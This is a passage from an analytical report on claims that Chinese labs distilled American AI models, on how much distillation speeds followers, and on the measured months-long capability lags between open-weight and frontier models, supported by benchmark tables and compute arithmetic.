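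The accusations grew over the year. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The same month, American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

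*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China's government had warned it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba did not respond when the state-run Global Times asked about the June accusation. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to curb China's progress and said that companies throughout the industry use distillation.

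The numbers come from the accusers' records. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It adds that benchmarks can't separate distillation's contribution to Chinese models' progress from that of Chinese engineering. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* likewise notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

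Models' own outputs provide some evidence of distillation. Lambert notes that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude, which he attributes to training on Claude's text. Epoch AI mentions analyses of unusual word choices that suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give them. Such clues can't show how much a model gained from the text, or even that its developer queried Claude or Gemini directly. Developers can also collect model outputs from public websites, as Gudibande and colleagues did for most of their ChatGPT data.

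### How much distillation explains

Lambert, who has worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, tried to estimate from the February figures how much the exchanges would have helped each company. DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges, which he thinks would have had a negligible effect on its next model. MiniMax had over 13 million and Moonshot 3.4 million. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, those two together come to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of comparable data, so this is enough to make a real difference to the stages after pretraining. Still, Lambert did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities.

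In August, Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argued that distillation was becoming less important. Developers use a teacher's solutions mainly to get a student started in a new domain, then improve it with extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. The student has to learn mostly from its own attempts, because another model's attempts don't show what the student gets wrong. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, but Lambert thinks the numbers were too small to matter and that the strongest models are too expensive to use this way at scale.

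According to Lambert, teams building open reasoning models have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller teacher often works better. This resembles the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues describe, though the cause may be different.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, reaches a similar conclusion from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. Beren calls such data a helpful start but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions. Chinese companies use American models because it is cheaper, but they could pay experts too if they lost access to those models.

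Neither side is neutral. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and the sceptics, Lambert and Beren, have worked on models trained with other models' outputs. But the sceptics give specific reasons that others can check. The accusers' figures measure how often someone used a model, not how much the student model improved as a result.

### Distillation as a compute multiplier

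Distillation can be added to the earlier arithmetic as a multiplier, m, on the follower's effective compute. If the leader has R times as much effective compute, distillation reduces the ratio to R/m, and the time lag becomes

t = ln(R/m) / ln G years,

where G is the yearly growth in effective compute. The table uses R = 10 and G = 14, and the earlier estimate of 9 ECI points per tenfold difference in compute.

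| Multiplier | Remaining compute ratio | Time lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distillation) | 10 | 10 months | 9 ECI points |
| 2 | 5 | 7 months | 6 points |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5 months | 5 points |
| 5 | 2 | 3 months | 3 points |
| 10 | 1 | none | none |

Busbridge and colleagues' examples correspond to multipliers of about 1.3 and 2. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Part of its evidence is that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Other methods also contributed to that result, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six. Epoch AI also describes OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled from larger ones. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller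 model may have several times fewer parameters.

The multiplier also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with other Qwen models and found that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond, but by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. A follower that needs only a narrow skill may therefore save far more compute than the table suggests.

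The table overstates how much high multipliers shorten the lag, because a follower can't distil a model before it is released. Suppose the leader releases a model three months after finishing it, and the follower needs another three months to collect answers and train. Distillation alone can't reduce the lag below six months, so in this example raising the multiplier above about 2.7 doesn't shorten it further.

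A constant multiplier doesn't change how fast the follower improves. If the follower's compute budget is fixed while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year, the widening compute gap cancels a threefold multiplier in about ten months. The earlier estimates of catch-up progress, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, already include some of the benefits of distillation, so applying a separate multiplier to them would count those benefits twice.

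### Limits of distillation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can't directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already exists. Followers also need access to that teacher. Leaders can reserve their best models for internal use or selected customers, hide reasoning traces, limit who can open an account and watch for suspicious use. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation. But he doubts that companies can stop distillation completely while selling access to their models, and expects restrictions on chips to have much more effect.

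Some skills transfer better than others. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but only 47% of it on GPQA Diamond and 36% on AIME. The student easily beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but lost to it on science and programming. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep its broad range of abilities. It also suspects that developers tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. If so, test scores would make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

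Students sometimes outperform their teachers. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, students larger than their teachers could reach a lower loss, but with enough distillation data their loss rose back towards the teacher's. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of its largest model, Opus, and believes that much of this came from distilling Opus internally. That shows a student can pass its teacher when its developer also has good data and improves the model quickly. But these advantages come from the developer's own work, and DeepSeek concluded that going further would probably take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

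### Do followers depend on leaders continuing to advance?

Some commentators argue that Chinese progress would stop or slow sharply without access to American models. We can test this with the multiplier. Suppose a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute gets a threefold multiplier from distillation, and the leader stops advancing. The follower catches up in about five months. Its own effective compute is still only a third of the leader's, and it has no better model to learn from, so it needs another five months of ordinary growth before it can pass the leader.

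On these assumptions, the follower's progress stalls for a few months and then resumes. If the leader's halt also ended the follower's gains from better methods, leaving only the fivefold yearly growth in its training compute, the stall would last about eight months. A follower that lost access to the leader's models while the leader kept advancing would have a similar one-off delay of about five months, then improve at its old rate from further behind.

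Experiments also show that models can learn to reason without a teacher. R1-Zero did so, although its base model might have seen other models' reasoning in its pretraining data. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model existed. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2024 AIME to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. A model of similar size distilled from R1 scored 55.5%, so a teacher still helps a great deal.

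Developers can also distill from models other than the leader's. The American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Chinese developers could likewise learn from each other's open models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

Losing access to leaders' outputs would probably hurt some companies more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for small independent developers and milder for large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that changes in access to teacher models won't decide the balance between open and closed models. Both are untested forecasts,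 since no major developer is known to have lost all access.

Followers probably depend most on leaders in new domains, where their own models can't yet solve enough problems to learn from their own attempts. Lambert's example is a benchmark of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A few good solutions from one of those models could save a follower a great deal of trial and error. In mathematics and programming, many models are now good enough to teach, so losing access to the leader's model would matter much less.

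## How large the gaps are in practice

According to the earlier arithmetic, a follower with the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute should be about 10 months and 9 ECI points behind. Researchers can't test this directly on the newest models, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a company's service. The developers of open-weight models usually have much less compute. In most of these comparisons, open-weight models were three to eight months behind in 2025 and 2026, less than the arithmetic predicts.

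### Lags on general indexes

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). For each ECI score both groups reached, it measured how much later the open-weight models got there. The average capability gap was 7 ECI points (interval 0 to 14). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for part of 2024.

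For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (interval 7 to 11). This time, for each day, it identified the best open-weight model available and counted the days since closed models had moved significantly ahead of it. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated two models as level if the open-weight one beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favours followers, because a model that is probably worse can count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

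*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by then its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards. An average over many days includes this wait between releases, which a lag measured at release omits. By Raschka's count, the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These figures don't allow for errors in the scores, so they are closer in method to Epoch AI's six-month estimate than to its four-month one.

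Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed models on METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task models can complete. Closed models' time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. Open-weight models' time horizon doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and small changes in the fitted trends could move that date a long way.

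### Public and private tests

Open-weight models look further behind closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, than on public ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

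One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. But the way private tests are run could also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score.

CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check the set-up. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks CAISI had chosen in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

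| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity, public) | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |

Secrecy can't explain the whole pattern, since one of the largest gaps is on a public cybersecurity test. Difficulty also matters, because both models are near the ceiling on GPQA Diamond and their scores there have to be close, while the last three tests are hard enough to allow a large gap.

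Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8, although Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### Cybersecurity and other skills

Several organisations have measured the lag in cybersecurity, where it determines how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two tests of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human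 expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

By October, the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it 6 to 7 months behind on a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. This doesn't necessarily mean the lag had grown since AISI's tests, because the two organisations used different tasks.

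All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. They don't show how long followers will take to reach the leader's present level, which could be much longer if the leader has just made a big advance. AISI saw such an advance in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in cyber ability since its testing began. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest frontier models.

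Lags and gaps also differ between other skills. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenAI's Sol on a set of computer terminal tasks, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8. On professional knowledge work, Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Most of these results come from companies that sell the models.

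### Why the estimates differ

| Models and test | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Best open-weight models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, METR's time horizon | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
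| Open-weight models, 9 public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models, 8 private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI's tests | June 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, AISI's cybersecurity tests | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test probably affects estimates of the gap most. Estimates based on general indexes, which consist largely of public benchmarks, are mostly at the low end. The rule for deciding when a follower has caught up also changes the result, by two months in Epoch AI's case. Some estimates are averages over months or years, while others describe one model on one day, when it may be new or about to be replaced.

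The size of the gap also depends on which followers are measured. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. This average is longer than the one for open-weight models, partly because some of the best early open-weight models were American.

These differences make it hard to tell whether followers are catching up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that they are. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose benchmarks used in each, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of the era. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after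 six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are too few to establish a trend, though, and the leaders had already advanced further by the time followers matched those first models. The comparison of 17 benchmarks showed the opposite trend, in which the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has also said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

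### Convergence on LM Arena

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied gaps in Elo ratings on LM Arena, a website that calculates the ratings from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues averaged the gaps across eight categories of prompt, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

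| Gap between the leader and the | Change from July 2024 to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10th-ranked model | −53% |
| 20th-ranked model | −61% |
| 50th-ranked model | −66% |

Some narrowing would happen even if no developer got closer to the leader, because the 50th-ranked model gets better as companies release more models, and a single company can hold several of the top places. To correct for companies with several top models, Raman and colleagues counted developers instead of models. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the leader does have more close competitors.

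They also tested whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. For 12 developers, they compared each new model's improvement in a category with the developer's earlier gap to its best rival. They controlled for the developer's usual progress in that category and the whole field's progress that quarter. The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, so a gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and largest for weaker models.

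A coefficient like this can arise by chance. If an unlucky set of votes makes a model's rating in one category too low, the gap looks large, and the next model seems to improve a lot. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone doesn't explain the result. They don't claim that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence.

Their paper also contains a theorem about when such gaps disappear. Suppose that a follower always improves by at least a fixed share β of its gap. Then

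β × gap ≤ improvement.

If the improvements shrink towards zero, the gap must too. In the model, diminishing returns make the improvements shrink because no developer invests more than a certain amount in one period. In practice, leading developers have increased their training compute about fivefold a year, so their improvements need not shrink, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap will close.

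LM Arena's results are also limited evidence about compute. The 10th-ranked model may come from a company with as much compute as the leader. And if many models can answer most prompts well, voters can't reward the abilities in which the leader is still ahead.

### Models with estimated compute

Testing the theory more closely requires pairs of models whose training compute is at least roughly known. The data Epoch AI published with its 2026 estimate include several such pairs.

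| Model with more compute | Model with less compute | Compute ratio | Release of the second model | Capability gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 104 | 16 days later | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 11 | 173 days later | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8 | 93 days later | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | 13 | 2 days earlier | 9.2 |

At 9 points per tenfold difference in compute, Grok 4 should have been 18 points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. It was less than 2 points ahead. But Grok 4 is a poor example of what a leading developer can do with that much compute, since GPT-5 outscored it with far less, and Epoch AI thinks xAI's models were probably inefficient for their size.

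The comparison between GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is more informative. GPT-5 used 11 times as much compute, and effective compute grows 14-fold a year, so a follower should need about 11 months to match it. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 in under six months. The updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three months, while the formula predicts nine to ten.

In the last pair, by contrast, OpenAI made both models and released them in the same week. The one with a thirteenth of the compute scored 9.2 points lower, close to the gap of about 10 that the arithmetic predicts. One pair is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have chosen not to make its free model as good as it could. Still, one would expect this result if the arithmetic is roughly right when methods are the same, and followers elsewhere have some additional advantage.

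The scores are too uncertain to rank the first two pairs reliably. Epoch AI's intervals for Grok 4 (144 to 154) and Qwen3 (142 to 153) overlap, as do those for GPT-5 (146 to 158) and Kimi K2.5 (145 to 155). The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative" and those for the two Chinese models "likely". It estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but Ho and colleagues' estimate was closer to 10^26, which would raise the ratio of GPT-5's compute to Kimi K2.5's from 11 to 17.

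Comparing other pairs of models would give different results. Among models that Epoch AI estimates were trained with 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, scores range from 141 for gpt-oss-120b to 148 for Kimi K2.5. Some of that spread comes from progress between their release dates, but much of it comes from differences in how well developers use their compute.

### The followers' unexplained advantage

The measured lags can be turned into an estimate of how much more followers get from each unit of compute. They look back to when the leader had the follower's present score, so the relevant growth rate is the leader's. Suppose that the leader has ten times as much compute, that its effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and that the follower is four months behind. Four months ago, the leader's effective compute was lower by a factor of

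14^(4/12) = 2.4.

The follower therefore performs as if the leader had only 2.4 times as much compute, although the leader actually has 10 times as much. So each unit of the follower's compute seems about four times as effective as the leader's (10 / 2.4 ≈ 4).

The multiplier depends heavily on the lag and the growth rate. The last column assumes that effective compute grows 36-fold a year, the rate needed to raise the frontier by 14 ECI points a year if each tenfold increase adds 9 points.

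| Measured lag | Multiplier at 14-fold growth | Multiplier at 36-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 4 months | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 8 months | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 months | 1.1 | 0.5 |

With the eight-month lag CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the advantage is small at the lower growth rate and disappears at the higher one. A multiplier below 1 would mean followers get less from their compute than leaders do.

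The multiplier also varies across other measures. For GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, methods that improve 2.8-fold a year would reduce the compute ratio from 11 to 7 over the 173 days between their releases. The remaining gap of 1.8 points corresponds to a compute ratio of only 1.6, so the multiplier is about 4.4. Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizon rises as the 0.45 power of compute. Mozilla's task-length ratio of 1.74 therefore corresponds to a compute ratio of 3.4, compared with the assumed 10, which gives a multiplier of about 3.

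The average gap in ECI points gives a much lower multiplier, only 1.3. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points in early 2026, whereas a tenfold compute ratio predicts a gap of 9. At 14 points a year, 8 points is a lag of almost seven months, much closer to Epoch AI's stricter estimate of six months than to its headline figure of four. The headline lag is short partly because Epoch AI counts models as level when it can't tell them apart. The true multiplier for a typical follower is probably between 1 and 5, with 4 towards the upper end.

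### Possible causes

Distillation alone could account for a multiplier of 4, since Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it reduces the compute needed several-fold. Followers also copy leaders' methods, but copying explains part of the multiplier only if it reduces an advantage leaders would otherwise have.

A shortage of compute might also lead developers to use it better. DeepSeek, for example, invented a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO as well as its memory-saving design. Epoch AI points out that a risky new method costs less to try in a small training run than in a large one, so leaders may keep to methods they trust. But it doubts that followers innovate faster overall, because leaders can run more experiments.

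Tuning to benchmarks would raise followers' scores without making their models equally useful. The difference between public and private test results suggests that this matters. If a follower is four months behind on public tests and eight months behind on private ones, using the private figure lowers the multiplier from 4.1 to 1.7. Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their selection of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily use, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

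The real compute ratio may also be smaller than ten. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so for those models the ratio is at most about ten. If it were four, the formula would predict a lag of a little over six months even if followers had no special advantage.

Researchers can't separate these causes with existing data, because companies often benefit from several at once. The effects also multiply. A twofold saving from distillation, a 1.5-fold gain from tuning and a 1.4-fold gain from better engineering would together give a multiplier of about 4, as would a fourfold saving from distillation alone. Telling these cases apart would require private test results and reliable compute figures, both for followers that use leaders' outputs and for followers that don't. But followers have little reason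 to reveal which models' outputs they trained on.

### Open weights and unreleased models

Having open weights is an imperfect proxy for having less compute. Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that Llama used more training compute, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP compared with 2.7 × 10^25. Its developer, Meta, is a rich company that chose to release the weights. Meta has since released a leading model, Muse Spark, without open weights. Such a change in policy can make open-weight models lag further behind even if no developer has lost any compute.

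Some followers also keep their best models closed. Alibaba releases the weights of most of its models but not its strongest ones, according to Epoch AI, so comparisons of open-weight models can make Alibaba look further behind than it is. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, yet Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026 by Raschka's measure, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three months behind.

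The lags in this section understate the leaders' advantage because they are measured from the day a leader released a model, and the leader may have finished it long before. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it took 114 days to turn the model into a public release, Fable.

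Followers also take time to release a model after training it, so only the difference between the two delays distorts the apparent lag. If a leader waits 114 days and a follower releases its model immediately, an apparent lag of four months is really almost eight, and the multiplier falls from 4.1 to 1.8. During those months, the leader can also use the better model in its own research.
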